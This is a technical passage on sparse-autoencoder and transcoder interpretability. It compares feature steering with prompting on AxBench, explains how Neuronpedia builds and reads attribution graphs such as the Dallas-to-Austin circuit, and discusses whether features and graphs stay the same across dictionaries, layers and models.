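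Removing one of the two features leaves part of the effect. Suppose both features belong to the same dictionary and are active at strength 2, so together they contribute 2 + 1.4 = 3.4 along $a$. Clamping the first to zero leaves 1.4, or 41% of the original. Orthogonal Decomp with a strength of 0 removes everything along $a$, including the near-copy's share, but leaves about half of the near-copy's contribution along its own direction.

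Removing one near-copy of a feature has no effect in contexts where only the other is active. Zhang and Wang's feature for "the" and its near-copy for possessives were rarely active on the same token, so a user who removed the first would see no change after "whose". Similarly, clamping the "starts with S" feature to zero does nothing on the word "short", because absorption has already left it inactive there.

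### Steering with one fragment of a split feature

The earlier example of colours and shapes shows the error to expect when steering with one fragment of a split feature. The direction for "blue square" is (0.71, 0.71), so steering with it at a strength of 1.41 adds one unit of "blue" and one unit of "square", even if the user only wanted more blue. Adding "blue square", "blue circle" and "blue triangle" at 0.47 each still gives one unit of "blue", but only a third of a unit of each shape. If the shapes are at right angles to one another, their combined magnitude is 0.58, compared with 1 for "blue square" alone. If the user wanted to remove blue instead, any fragments they left out would still be active.

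The closest test of this idea is in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026). Many steering methods rank features by how differently they activate on wanted and unwanted text, then combine the top few hundred. If a concept has split, some of its fragments may rank too low to be chosen. Liu and colleagues kept the number of features the same but replaced some of them with the top features' nearest neighbours by decoder cosine similarity. They also scaled each neighbour's strength by its cosine similarity.

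The experiments tested this with four ranking methods on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-2-2B. The tasks were to make text less toxic, to change its sentiment and to control whether the model relied on its memory or on a conflicting passage. The success rate rose in all 24 combinations of method, model and task, with a median gain of about 1.2 percentage points. The largest gain was in detoxifying Llama's output, from 80.80% to 85.30%, and the smallest was 0.02 points. In a separate comparison on Gemma, neighbours also did better than random features from the same pool. With one ranking method, neighbours scored 70.22% and random features scored 66.97%.

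These gains are consistent with splitting, but the experiment did not start from a known parent feature and the features it split into. The neighbours that Liu and colleagues list, with labels from Neuronpedia, are mostly too distant to be near-copies. A feature for strong frustration or anger has a neighbour for profanity at a cosine similarity of 0.20. Another feature, about differing values in relationships, has a much closer neighbour (0.44), but its label concerns programming errors. Liu and colleagues calculate that similarities above 0.24 are very unlikely to arise by chance, and six of the ten listed neighbours are below that.

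The Eiffel Tower experiment gives less reason to combine features. dlouapre found 19 features for the tower across seven layers, and used a search to tune the strengths of two of them together, then of eight. Neither combination was much better than the single feature at layer 15. The features may have been redundant, since some of them shared top activating texts. But the search was noisy, so it may also have missed the best strengths.

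Combining fragments of a split feature seems to help a little in some tasks. A direct test would be to steer with a feature like "San Francisco" and with each of the eleven features that replace it, then compare the outputs, using steering vectors of equal length.

### AxBench and the simple baselines

AxBench, a benchmark from January 2025, is the main evidence against steering with SAE features. It gives a steered model ordinary instructions, and a language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the target concept ($c$), follows the instruction ($i$) and reads fluently ($f$). The score is the harmonic mean:

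$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any rating makes the overall score zero. An answer that repeats "Eiffel Eiffel Eiffel" therefore scores zero, however well it includes the concept.

The SAE features in the benchmark came from Gemma Scope, and their concepts were the labels on Neuronpedia. Arad and colleagues list the results for Gemma-2-9B-IT alongside their own, which appear in the last two rows:

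| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA, which trains small additions to the model's weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as AxBench reported them | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, Arad and colleagues' repeat | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, keeping only features with a strong effect on output | 0.546 | 0.470 |

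In the original results, asking the model to include the concept worked more than five times as well as steering with the features. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that prompting has an advantage because developers train chat models to follow instructions. But a user who only wants a certain kind of text has no reason to give up that advantage.

### Choosing features by their effect on the output

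Arad and colleagues argue that AxBench used the wrong features because it chose them by their labels, which may not describe a feature's effect. They propose choosing features by an output score instead. To compute it, they run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience,", amplify the feature strongly and measure the probability of the tokens the feature promotes. This takes one run of the model per feature and no examples of the concept.

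In Gemma-2-2B, feature 9508 at layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and promotes forms of it, but its output score is almost zero. Weak steering with it had no effect, and strong steering made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". By contrast, feature 8827 at layer 22 promotes forms of "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

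Filtering accounts for only part of the improvement on AxBench. The filtered features score about three times as high as those in the original results, but Arad and colleagues' unfiltered features also scored higher than the original ones. Filtering raised the score in their own repeat by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. The filter also discards features that steer badly, along with the concepts they were meant to represent, so the last row of the table covers fewer concepts than the others, and its higher average doesn't help a user who needs one of the missing concepts.

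Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features but gave them new labels. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and looked for features whose activity matched a tag. After filtering by output score, they kept the 50 best pairs of feature and tag. On several of the sites, steering with these features scored close to LoRA on AxBench, but still below prompting. Steering with a hundred random features and their Neuronpedia labels did about as badly as AxBench had reported.

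Their results complicate the argument for output scores, because leaving that filter out made only a modest difference. Features that matched a tag also steered better than random ones when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels. So activations can help identify good features for steering, at least when labelled examples are available and the match is close.

Activation statistics are a poor guide to steering effects in other settings. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) describes a test of the ten features with the largest statistical coefficients for each task. The coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effect of a small steering push. The effect had the opposite sign from the coefficient in 21% to 50% of task-feature pairs, depending on the setting, and 50% is no better than chance.

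Later work has narrowed the gap between SAE features and trained methods such as LoRA, mainly by selecting features more carefully, but none of it has matched prompting on AxBench. Prompting also did better for the Eiffel Tower model, which scored 0.44 with additive steering and 1.67 with an instruction to mention the tower. Clamping and a penalty on repeated words improved the model, but dlouapre still found prompting better.

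### Features against activation differences

A steering vector can also come from examples, without a dictionary. The researcher runs the model on prompts with and without an instruction, and takes the difference between the average activations. Xie compared these vectors with single Gemma Scope features, which Xie chose because they were among the most active features with the instruction and not without it. For the maths tests, worked examples took the place of the instruction. The figures are percentages of correct answers, or of answers in the right format:

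| Task | SAE feature | Activation difference | Prompt only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K maths problems, Gemma-2-2B | 18.88 | 13.04 | 18.43 (answer starts with "Since") |
| GSM8K maths problems, Gemma-2-9B | 52.16 | 58.68 | 51.55 (answer starts with "to") |
| SVAMP maths problems, Gemma-2-9B | 70.80 | 56.00 | 68.30 (answer starts with "to") |
| JSON format, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 43.90 | 97.56 | 67.07 ("JSON" added to the prompt) |
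| Lowercase only, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 92.22 | 95.56 | 80.00 (instruction) |
| Uppercase only, Gemma-2-9B-IT | 81.61 | 65.52 | 70.11 (instruction) |

Neither method was better overall. The features did better on most of the maths tests, much worse on JSON, and about the same at answering in another language. They failed completely at including a particular word. Putting eight worked examples in the prompt beat both methods on maths, scoring 69.68% on GSM8K with the larger model.

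In the JSON experiment, Xie tried three features whose Neuronpedia labels all concern JSON. Feature 5340 produced valid output 43.9% of the time, feature 720 produced it 25.61% of the time and feature 7211 never did. Someone who treated the three as duplicates because of their labels could have picked the one that did not work.

### Whether steering confirms a label

Showing that a feature steers usefully is different from showing that its label names the cause, but Jørgensen and Hansen argue that steering can also test the label. A label based only on activating texts may reflect a quirk of the sample, whereas steering is an experiment. If amplifying a feature labelled "baseball" makes the model write about baseball in answer to unrelated questions, they argue, that confirms the label.

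Steering is good evidence for a label when the label predicts a specific result and that result appears. It is much better evidence than more activating texts, because it tests the feature's effect. But in Xie's experiment, the two features that steered best towards lowercase had labels unrelated to letter case, one about audio and the other about punctuation. The feature that steered best towards capitals had a label about rules and conditions in user agreements. Xie suggests that such documents often use capitals, which would make the label partly right, but nobody could have predicted the effect from it. Xie recommends treating Neuronpedia's labels as supplementary.

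The maths features raise the same doubt. Steering Gemma-2-2B with the feature that helped it worked almost exactly as well as starting its answer with "Since". The feature may represent reasoning, or it may just make the model write a word that tends to introduce an explanation, and either would raise the score. In Arad and colleagues' experiments, a feature whose top promoted token was "contact" made the model repeatedly write "lenses" instead of "contact", since "lenses" often follows that word.

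Steering results also call for caution because the best strength for the Eiffel Tower feature was about twice the highest recorded activation. An effect at that level may not show what the feature does on ordinary text. Steering can also work with partly random dictionaries. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) note in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* that such dictionaries in Korznikov and colleagues' study edited model behaviour about as well as fully trained ones.

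A failure to steer does not disprove a label either. Hoang and colleagues removed individual features from Gemma-2-2B, each in many contexts, and measured how the model's next-token scores changed. At layer 12, the immediate change always lies along the feature's decoder direction, but later layers process it differently depending on the rest of the text. Few features had one consistent effect on the output. The effects of features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, usually spread over several directions, while the effects of those tied to operations, such as copying a word, had hardly any direction in common.

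The copying result makes sense because the output depends on which word the model is copying. Such features can still be essential. In a task where the model had to match words in the prompt to a label, removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while removing nine other features that were similarly active left it at 93.6% on average. A label like "copies an earlier word" could therefore be correct even though steering the feature in a single direction would not show it.

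A stricter test of a label would compare the effects of steering with the feature, with its neighbours and with random directions, using vectors of equal length. It would also remove the feature on text where it is normally active. If a neighbour with a different label steers just as well, the experiment has confirmed only something the two directions share.

### Why a feature that is not unique can still be useful

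For steering, it does not matter whether another training run would have found the same feature. The direction only has to push the model the right way without too many side effects, and many directions can do that. Suppose the ideal direction for a concept is $a$, and a dictionary has a feature whose direction has a cosine of $c$ with it. To get one unit of push along $a$, the user needs a strength of $1/c$, which also adds an unwanted push of

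$$\frac{\sqrt{1 - c^2}}{c}$$

at right angles to $a$. At a cosine of 0.95, the unwanted push is 0.33. At 0.7 it is 1.02, slightly larger than the intended one. Whether that does any harm depends on what the model does with the extra direction, so two features that count as duplicates under the usual threshold can differ noticeably as steering tools.

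## Attribution graphs built from catalogue features

Steering changes one or a few features and shows the effect on the output. An attribution graph traces the intermediate steps by which the features active on one prompt combined to produce the next token. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski of Anthropic's fellows programme developed the library that makes the graphs, and Decode Research built the interface on Neuronpedia. A user types a prompt and within seconds gets a diagram whose nodes are mostly catalogue features.

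### How the site builds a graph

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe the method, which works as follows:

1. The program runs the prompt through the model and records which earlier tokens each token attended to, along with the rescaling factors inside the model. It holds both fixed from then on.
2. Transcoders stand in for the model's MLP blocks. Each feature that is active on a token becomes a node. The prompt's tokens are nodes too, as are the likeliest next tokens, up to ten of them or as many as make up 95% of the probability.
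3. Whatever the transcoders miss becomes an error node, one for each layer and token.
4. The program calculates the direct effect of every node on every later one. These effects are the edges.
5. It prunes the nodes and edges with the least influence on the output.

With everything else fixed, an edge is a simple product. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its parts for transcoders that cover one layer each. Including the source feature's strength, the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

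$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \; e_t^{\top} J \, d_s$$

where $a_s$ is the strength of the source feature, $d_s$ is its decoder direction and $e_t$ is the target's encoder row. The matrix $J$ describes how the fixed parts of the model carry a change from one place to the other. Suppose a "Dallas" feature has strength 2 and direction (0.6, 0.8), a "Texas" feature has the encoder row (1, 0.5), and $J$ passes the vector on unchanged. The edge is then 2 × (0.6 + 0.4) = 2.

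Pruning also has to count indirect effects. In this made-up graph, each share is an edge's absolute weight divided by the total for all edges into the same target:

| Source | Target | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Texas" feature | " Austin" | 6 | 0.6 |
| "say a capital" feature | " Austin" | 3 | 0.3 |
| Error node A | " Austin" | −1 | 0.1 |
| " Dallas" token | "Texas" feature | 4 | 0.8 |
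| Error node B | "Texas" feature | 1 | 0.2 |
| " capital" token | "say a capital" feature | 2 | 1.0 |

Multiplying the shares along a path gives a node's influence on the output. For " Dallas" this is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, and for error node B it is 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. The *circuit-tracer* package page gives the default thresholds as 0.8 for nodes and 0.98 for edges, so pruning keeps the smallest set of nodes with at least 80% of the total influence. In this example, pruning keeps the two features and the two tokens and removes both error nodes.

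The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. In the example, the tokens have 0.48 + 0.30 = 0.78 and the error nodes 0.22, so the score is 0.78. Completeness, a more lenient score, measures how much of each node's direct input comes from something other than an error node, and gives influential nodes more weight. Neuronpedia's *fall update* says the site has displayed both scores since November 2025, for the whole graph and for the part a user has selected.

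*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that adding the error nodes to the transcoders' outputs reproduces the original model exactly on the prompt being analysed. This would be true even of very bad transcoders, so it is not evidence that the features are the right ones.

### From a node to its catalogue page

The model and source set in the graph file, together with a node's layer and index, identify the node's catalogue page. In the site's graph for "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", one node is named 21_5943_10, which means layer 21, feature 5943, token 10, counting from zero. The graph's page on Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracer* lists the source set as gemmascope-transcoder-16k, so the node's entry is gemma-2-2b/21-gemmascope-transcoder-16k/5943. Researchers who upload a graph can instead point to feature files on their own server, but the nodes then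 have no catalogue entries.

One catalogue entry can appear as several nodes in a graph. Feature 15589 at layer 20 appears twice in the Dallas graph, once on the token " Dallas" and once on " is".

Hovering over a node shows the entry's label. Lin (2025) explains in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method* that the site relabelled layers 16 to 25 of these transcoders for this purpose, using the np_max-act-logits method described earlier. The old method labelled feature 5943 as a mixture of locations, political words and code, while the new one labelled it "cities". The new method also uses the token that follows each peak. It changed the label of feature 14110 at layer 20 from "citation numbers" to "say 8", because an 8 came next every time.

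### The Dallas graph

The model's answer to the Dallas prompt is "Austin". A plausible route is that "Dallas" leads to "Texas", and "Texas" and "capital" together lead to "Austin". To look for it, a user pins the nodes that seem important and groups those that seem to do the same job. Each group is a supernode. The link that Hanna and colleagues published contains 22 pinned feature nodes, 19 of them in these supernodes:

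| Supernode | Token | Members, as layer/index |
|---|---|---|
| capital | " capital" | 1/1000, 3/13984, 4/7671, 6/4662, 15/4494 |
| state | " state" | 0/13727, 6/4012 |
| Texas | " Dallas" | 4/13154, 7/6861, 14/2268, 16/25, 19/7477, 20/15589 |
| preposition followed by place name | " is" | 18/6101, 19/1445 |
| capital cities / say a capital city | " is" | 7/691, 16/4298, 17/7178, 21/5943 |

The edges only suggest a route. Users can test it by steering whole supernodes from the graph page. Lin (2025), in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*, reports three experiments with this prompt:

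| Change | Answer |
|---|---|
| None | Austin |
| Suppress the "capital" group | Texas |
| Suppress the "Texas" group | Albany |
| Add a California feature | Sacramento |

Without the "capital" feature, the model names the state, and without the "Texas" feature, it names the capital of New York. The California feature was not in the graph, so Lin found it by searching the catalogue, then chose a token position and a strength for it. Lin considers the results strong evidence for the route but not proof.

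In a similar test, Hanna and colleagues made a second graph, for a prompt about Oakland, to find the California features. They then multiplied the Texas features on " Dallas" by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original values, in layers 16 to 21. The probability of " Austin" fell from 0.441 to 0.087, and " Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 0.303.

These results are convincing because the answers are so specific. Damage to the model might well have produced nonsense or a vaguer continuation, but it would be unlikely to produce the capital of California. One weakness is that multiplying a feature by −4 goes well beyond removing it. Setting the Texas group to zero would be a cleaner test of whether the answer depends on it. Suppressing an equally active group of unrelated features would also make the test cleaner, but neither Lin nor Hanna and colleagues report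 that comparison.

### What a supernode brings together

Within each Dallas supernode, every feature comes from a different layer and therefore from a different dictionary. These supernodes group features that recur across layers rather than fragments of a split feature. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) gives the usual explanation that per-layer transcoders tend to learn the same feature again at each layer, which spreads one computation over several nodes. The similarity panel on feature pages would not have shown these groups because it searches only one dictionary by default.

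Another graph by Hanna and colleagues, for the prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" (Spanish for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), has a supernode that looks more like a collection of fragments. This supernode, "Spanish / non-English text", has 13 members, including four from the layer 24 dictionary and three from layer 25. When Hanna and colleagues set all 13 to −2 times their values, the model switched from Spanish to English and continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics".

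For one prompt, grouping features this way deals with most of the problems that split and repeated features cause, though it doesn't change the catalogue itself. The user doesn't need a similarity threshold, and features with very different directions can share a group, so a general feature could be grouped with one that has absorbed part of it. Suppressing the whole group also avoids removing one near-copy while leaving the others.

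However, the user has to decide which features belong in each group. "Spanish" and "non-English text" could be two groups. The Texas group includes feature 15589 on the token " Dallas" but not the same feature on " is", and someone else might have included both. A group's name is also a new label that nobody has scored. Steering a group shows only its combined effect, so a feature that contributes nothing can go unnoticed.

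### Whether supernodes can be reused

Neuronpedia saves supernodes with the graph. Users can store a selection with the Save button or share it as a link. Neuronpedia's file format has a field for supernodes in the section that records the display state. A supernode has no catalogue page or identifier. Its members' names include token positions, so the Texas group cannot be loaded into a graph where "Dallas" is the third word. Someone could remove the positions and put the six features in a user list, but would then have to check which are active on the new prompt.

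Individual entries do carry over between prompts. An example in Neuronpedia's *graph server* documentation adds feature 341 at layer 20, which belongs to the Spanish supernode, to a French version of the same prompt and removes a French feature. The most likely next token changes from " basket" to " baloncesto", the Spanish for basketball.

Hanna and colleagues call labelling and grouping "highly manual". Giuseppe Birardi's *Automated Circuit Interpretation via Probe Prompting* automates part of this work. A program measures each feature's activity on extra prompts designed to isolate particular concepts, classifies the features with fixed rules, and groups those with the same label into supernodes, which can be displayed on Neuronpedia. The selected parts of the graphs had a replacement score of about 0.54 and a completeness of about 0.83, so nearly half of the influence in these simplified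 graphs came from error nodes. But unlike a hand-made supernode, each group has a definition that another researcher could apply to a new prompt.

### Retraining the dictionary

A graph depends on its dictionary, and a retrained dictionary has different features. In the paper on graphs introduced earlier, Li measured how much of a graph stays the same after retraining, using SAEs on two small Pythia models. Each graph linked the features at one layer to those at the next, and Li checked its predictions by changing a feature and running the model again.

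Within a single TopK dictionary, a small change can swap one active feature for another. Suppose a dictionary keeps only the two highest-scoring features, and the top three scores are 5.0, 3.0 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers the second score by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1, the second feature's strength drops from 3.0 to 0 and the third's jumps from 0 to 3.0. An ordinary attribution graph keeps the original selection, so it predicts a change of −0.1 for the second feature and none for the third.

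Zeroing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries. In the main pair, the ordinary graph's predictions had a median error of 0.739, where 0 is perfect and 1 is the error from predicting no change. Li's "margin graph" applies the predicted changes to every score and selects again, which reduced the error to 0.121. At the number of interventions Li timed on a data-centre GPU, this took longer than rerunning the model.

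Better predictions of the features did not lead to better predictions of the output. Li tested whether each graph could predict how removing a feature changed the model's preference for the correct verb form, such as "are" after a plural subject. The average error was 0.146 for the ordinary graph, 0.285 for the margin graph and 0.237 for predicting no change. When features swap places, the reconstruction changes more than the model's own activation does, and an opposite change in the dictionary's error offsets the difference, so some of the swaps reflect the dictionary more than the model.

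Li then compared graphs from different seeds. Let $E$ be the encoder rows at the later layer, $D$ the decoder directions at the earlier one and $J$ the part of the model between them, so that a graph is $W = EJD$. If every direction in dictionary A is a combination of directions in dictionary B, so that $D_A = D_B M$, and the same holds for the encoder rows, $E_A = N E_B$, then

$$W_A = N E_B \, J \, D_B M = N W_B M$$

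One graph can then be calculated from the other without matching any features one to one. Real dictionaries fit these equations only approximately. Li scored the result by how much of the original graph it recovered, with 1 for all of it:

| Part of graph A to recover | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole graph | One-to-one matching | 0.22 |
| Whole graph | Combinations of features | 0.57 |
| Active features only | Combinations, using all of B's features | 0.85 |
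| Active features only | Combinations, using only B's active features | 0.47 |

The last two rows matter most to graph readers because graphs show only active features. Most of the connections exist in the retrained dictionary, but many pass through features that fell just below the selection cutoff. Adding back the tenth of inactive features closest to that cutoff recovered 73% of the loss, while adding back a random tenth recovered 11%.

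Neuronpedia's graphs may behave differently from those Li tested because they use transcoders on larger models, and the Gemma Scope transcoders keep every feature above a threshold instead of a fixed number of features. In the one pair of plain ReLU dictionaries that Li tested, feature strengths rise smoothly from zero, and the ordinary graph's error was only 0.075. A Gemma Scope feature's strength jumps when it crosses the threshold, so graphs built from these features could have some of the same problem, but Li did not measure this.

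*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports on pairs of transcoders for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B that differed only in their seed. In most configurations, more than half of the features that both runs found corresponded to single neurons in the model. Making the transcoders wider added few new features that appeared in both runs. A node for a feature that corresponds to a single neuron may therefore be more likely than other nodes to reappear in another team's graph.

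### Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders

Changing the type of transcoder is a bigger change than using a different seed. Cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to many later layers, are meant to replace chains of repeated features with single ones. In August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind published a comparison on Neuronpedia. On GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, cross-layer transcoders had better replacement scores than per-layer ones at the same sparsity, even with equal numbers of parameters, but the difference was not dramatic.

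Better reconstruction did not always give better graphs. Adding a direct linear connection to per-layer transcoders lowered their reconstruction error but generally did not reduce the influence of error nodes. In another experiment, the researchers trained transcoders further to keep the model's predictions closer to the original when all the transcoders were in place. The predictions improved, but the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

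Others have since trained similar transcoders with similar scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), a library for training cross-layer transcoders, reached a replacement score of about 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Such scores do not establish that a graph shows the steps the model actually takes. In Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism*, cross-layer transcoders found sensible features for how GPT-2 compares numbers, but the mechanism they showed differed in some ways from the one earlier researchers had identified by other methods.

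In *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Georg, Rick and colleagues built a toy model whose steps were known. It took four inputs, $a$ to $d$, and computed whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer made the two comparisons and the second combined them. A per-layer transcoder recovered both steps. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced every output perfectly without using any second-layer features, because its first-layer features wrote the final answer directly. A reader of its graph would conclude that the model works in one step.

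The training penalty encourages this shortcut. It depends on the length of a feature's decoder vectors concatenated into one vector, so a feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers adds $\sqrt{4} = 2$ to the penalty per unit of strength, while four separate features, one for each layer, would add 4.

Georg and colleagues found signs of the same effect in Gemma-2-2B. They studied why the model predicts " sell" in the MIT licence, a standard software licence that it has memorised. In the per-layer graph, a group of features promoting forms of "sell" combined with a group promoting present-tense verbs. The second group was active on 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of such verbs and on none of 20 controls. Pushing against it changed " sell" to " selling" and had a similar effect on an invented licence. In the cross-layer graph they found no counterpart to this group, and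 the word seemed to come almost directly from the input tokens. The cross-layer graph therefore suggests pure memorisation, whereas the per-layer graph suggests general grammar with some memorisation added.

The steering results favour the per-layer account, since steering the verb features can change the answer. But Georg and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows the model's true steps, and some steps in the per-layer account may be artefacts of the transcoders. The toy model is also tiny, with only 16 possible inputs.

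The Dallas route has held up better. Hanna and colleagues say they used cross-layer transcoders with 2.5 million features for their intervention, but the graph they link to is listed under Google's per-layer set. If both descriptions are right, a Texas step appears with either type of transcoder. Earlier Anthropic research also found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A broad step like "Texas" therefore seems more likely to persist when the dictionary changes than any particular list of nodes. For Gemma-2-2B, users can check this with the site's "Remix" button, which remakes a graph from the same prompt with the other type of transcoder.

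Both types may miss some structure. The joint report describes evidence that models represent numbers along a helix and add them using a kind of trigonometry, but graphs for addition contain features for particular combinations of inputs, like entries in a lookup table.

### Graphs with attention features

In an ordinary graph, attention is fixed, so the graph can show that information moved from " Dallas" to " is" but not why the model attended to " Dallas". In April 2026, Lin and colleagues announced graphs that partly address this, based on work by the OpenMOSS team. They include features from Lorsa, or low-rank sparse attention, which replaces a layer's attention with a much larger number of simple units. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) explains that, as in an SAE, only a few units are active on each token and each writes in a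 single direction, but a unit's strength depends on what it reads from earlier tokens.

These graphs draw on two source sets, one for transcoder features, shown as circles, and one for Lorsa features, shown as triangles. The file has a separate field for the Lorsa set. Both sets can have a feature with the same layer and index, so a program needs a node's type as well as its number to find the right entry. Selecting a triangle opens a different dashboard, which shows the earlier tokens that the feature drew on. Another list gives the pairs of features, one at each position, that did most to direct the attention. Pruning may have removed some of these features from the graph, so the file keeps them in a separate list.

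### Models and prompt length

The site can make graphs for only a few of the models in its catalogue:

| Model | Announced | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | May 2025 | Per-layer transcoders, with cross-layer ones added later |
| Qwen3-4B | August 2025 | Per-layer transcoders |
| Gemma 3 | January 2026 | Transcoders |
| Qwen3-1.7B | April 2026 | Transcoders and Lorsa |

Chanin and colleagues announced the Gemma 3 graphs along with a version of the library that supports any Hugging Face Transformers model that has trained transcoders. Researchers can upload the graphs they make with it.

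Prompts have to be short. In August 2025, Lin gave the limit for Qwen3-4B as 64 tokens and planned to raise it soon, but the site's announcements about graphs over the following eight months do not mention a new figure. Each extra token brings more active features, and by default the library includes at most 7,500 feature nodes. Each graph explains only one prediction. It can show how a model added 57 and 39, but explaining how the model adds in general would require comparing many graphs. The joint report lists that comparison as work still to be automated.

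## Comparing features across layers and models

Each attribution graph covers one model. To find out whether a result from a small model also applies to a larger one, a researcher has to compare features from different models. Neuronpedia has entries with labels about sources for at least four:

| | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source and index | 6-res-jb/498 | 4-res-sm/11119 | 19-gemmascope-transcoder-16k/10160 | 20-gemmascope-res-16k/2146 |
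| Label | "references to the source or origin of information or materials" | "phrases related to referencing sources or documentation" | "the word 'source' in different contexts" | "the word 'source' and contexts related to sourcing information" |
| Some promoted tokens | " sources", "books", "forge" | " docs", " http", " Wikipedia" | " sources", " source", ":" | " source", " Source", "getSource" |
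| Density | 0.026% | 0.601% | 17.976% | 0.087% |
| Numbers in an activation | 768 | 512 | 2,304 | 3,584 |

The promoted tokens suggest different features, although the labels could all describe one. On Neuronpedia, the top three tokens promoted by the Pythia feature are " docs", " http" and " https", so it seems to predict a link to documentation. The GPT-2 feature promotes "books" and "forge", which complete "sourcebooks" and "SourceForge". The Pythia feature is also active about 23 times as often as the GPT-2 feature, although some of that difference may be because Neuronpedia used web pages for GPT-2 and the Pile for the other three.

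### Why a cosine between two models means nothing

Cosine similarity cannot compare a vector of 512 numbers with one of 768, and it is not meaningful between different models even when the vectors have the same length. GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M both have activations of 768 numbers, but the first number in one has no connection with the first number in the other.

Suppose two copies of a model have two-dimensional activations, and someone rotates the second copy's activations by 90 degrees and adjusts its weights so that it still gives the same answers. A feature with direction (1, 0) in the original has direction (0, 1) in the copy. The cosine similarity between the two directions is 0, although the models behave identically.

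Angles within each model survive the rotation, so researchers can compare how features relate to one another. They can also compare when features are active, or translate a direction from one model to the other before taking the cosine. For the translation, they run both models on the same text and fit a matrix $M$ and a constant $c$ so that

$$h_B \approx M h_A + c$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations. A feature that adds $s\,d_A$ to the first activation changes the prediction for the second by $s\,M d_A$, so the comparison to make is $\cos(M d_A, d_B)$. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used maps of this kind to move whole sparse autoencoders between models of different sizes. They found that small and large models represent text in very similar ways.

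### Neighbouring layers of one model

Layers of one model share the residual stream, so their features can be compared without a translation. The Gemma Scope attention dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B are one exception. They take vectors of 2,048 numbers as input, while residual stream vectors have 2,304, so the cosine similarity between their feature directions and those of residual features is undefined.

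Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, matched features between layers using only the dictionaries' weights. Their method gives each feature $i$ at layer $A$ its own partner $P(i)$ at layer $B$, and chooses the partners that minimise

$$\sum_i \left\lVert \theta_i^A d_i^A - \theta_{P(i)}^B d_{P(i)}^B \right\rVert^2$$

Here $d$ is a decoder direction and $\theta$ is the threshold a feature must exceed to be active. The full method also compares encoder weights, but decoder directions alone worked about as well. Multiplying the direction by the threshold, called folding, accounts for the growth of activations from layer to layer and penalises pairs of features that work at different scales. After folding, two identical directions with thresholds of 2 and 6 have a squared distance of 16, while two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.9 and thresholds of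 2 have a squared distance of only 0.8.

Balagansky and colleagues checked the matches in Gemma-2-2B by having GPT-4o mini compare the features' Neuronpedia labels. Almost none of the pairs in the early layers had the same meaning, but the share that did rose after layer 10. Features from layers 10, 12 and 20 kept recognisably similar matches for about five layers.

The failures at early layers may partly reflect which dictionaries Neuronpedia hosts. Their average number of active features falls from 141 at layer 2 to 59 at layer 3, rises to 125 at layer 4, then stays between 68 and 83 from layer 5 to layer 24. When Balagansky and colleagues switched to dictionaries with more even sparsity, the matched features predicted the next layer's activations much better. Features at early layers may also be harder to label, which would make good matches look bad.

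One-to-one matching cannot show where a new feature came from. Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, instead compare a feature after a layer with every feature in three other dictionaries: one for the residual stream before the layer, one for the layer's MLP output and one for its attention output. For each dictionary $P$, they record the highest cosine,

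$$s^{(P)} = \max_k \; d \cdot d_k^{(P)}$$

and interpret the scores as follows:

| Match in the earlier residual stream | Match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The feature passed through unchanged |
| High | High | The layer processed an existing feature |
| Low | High | The layer created the feature |
| Low | Low | Cosine similarity gives no answer |

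Repeating this layer by layer gives a flow graph that traces a feature back through the model. In Gemma-2-2B, fewer new features appeared after layer 18. Laptev and colleagues tested the links by removing a feature's predecessor and checking whether the feature switched off. Removing the closest predecessor switched the feature off much more often than removing a random one of the five closest, so cosine similarity carried some information about cause.

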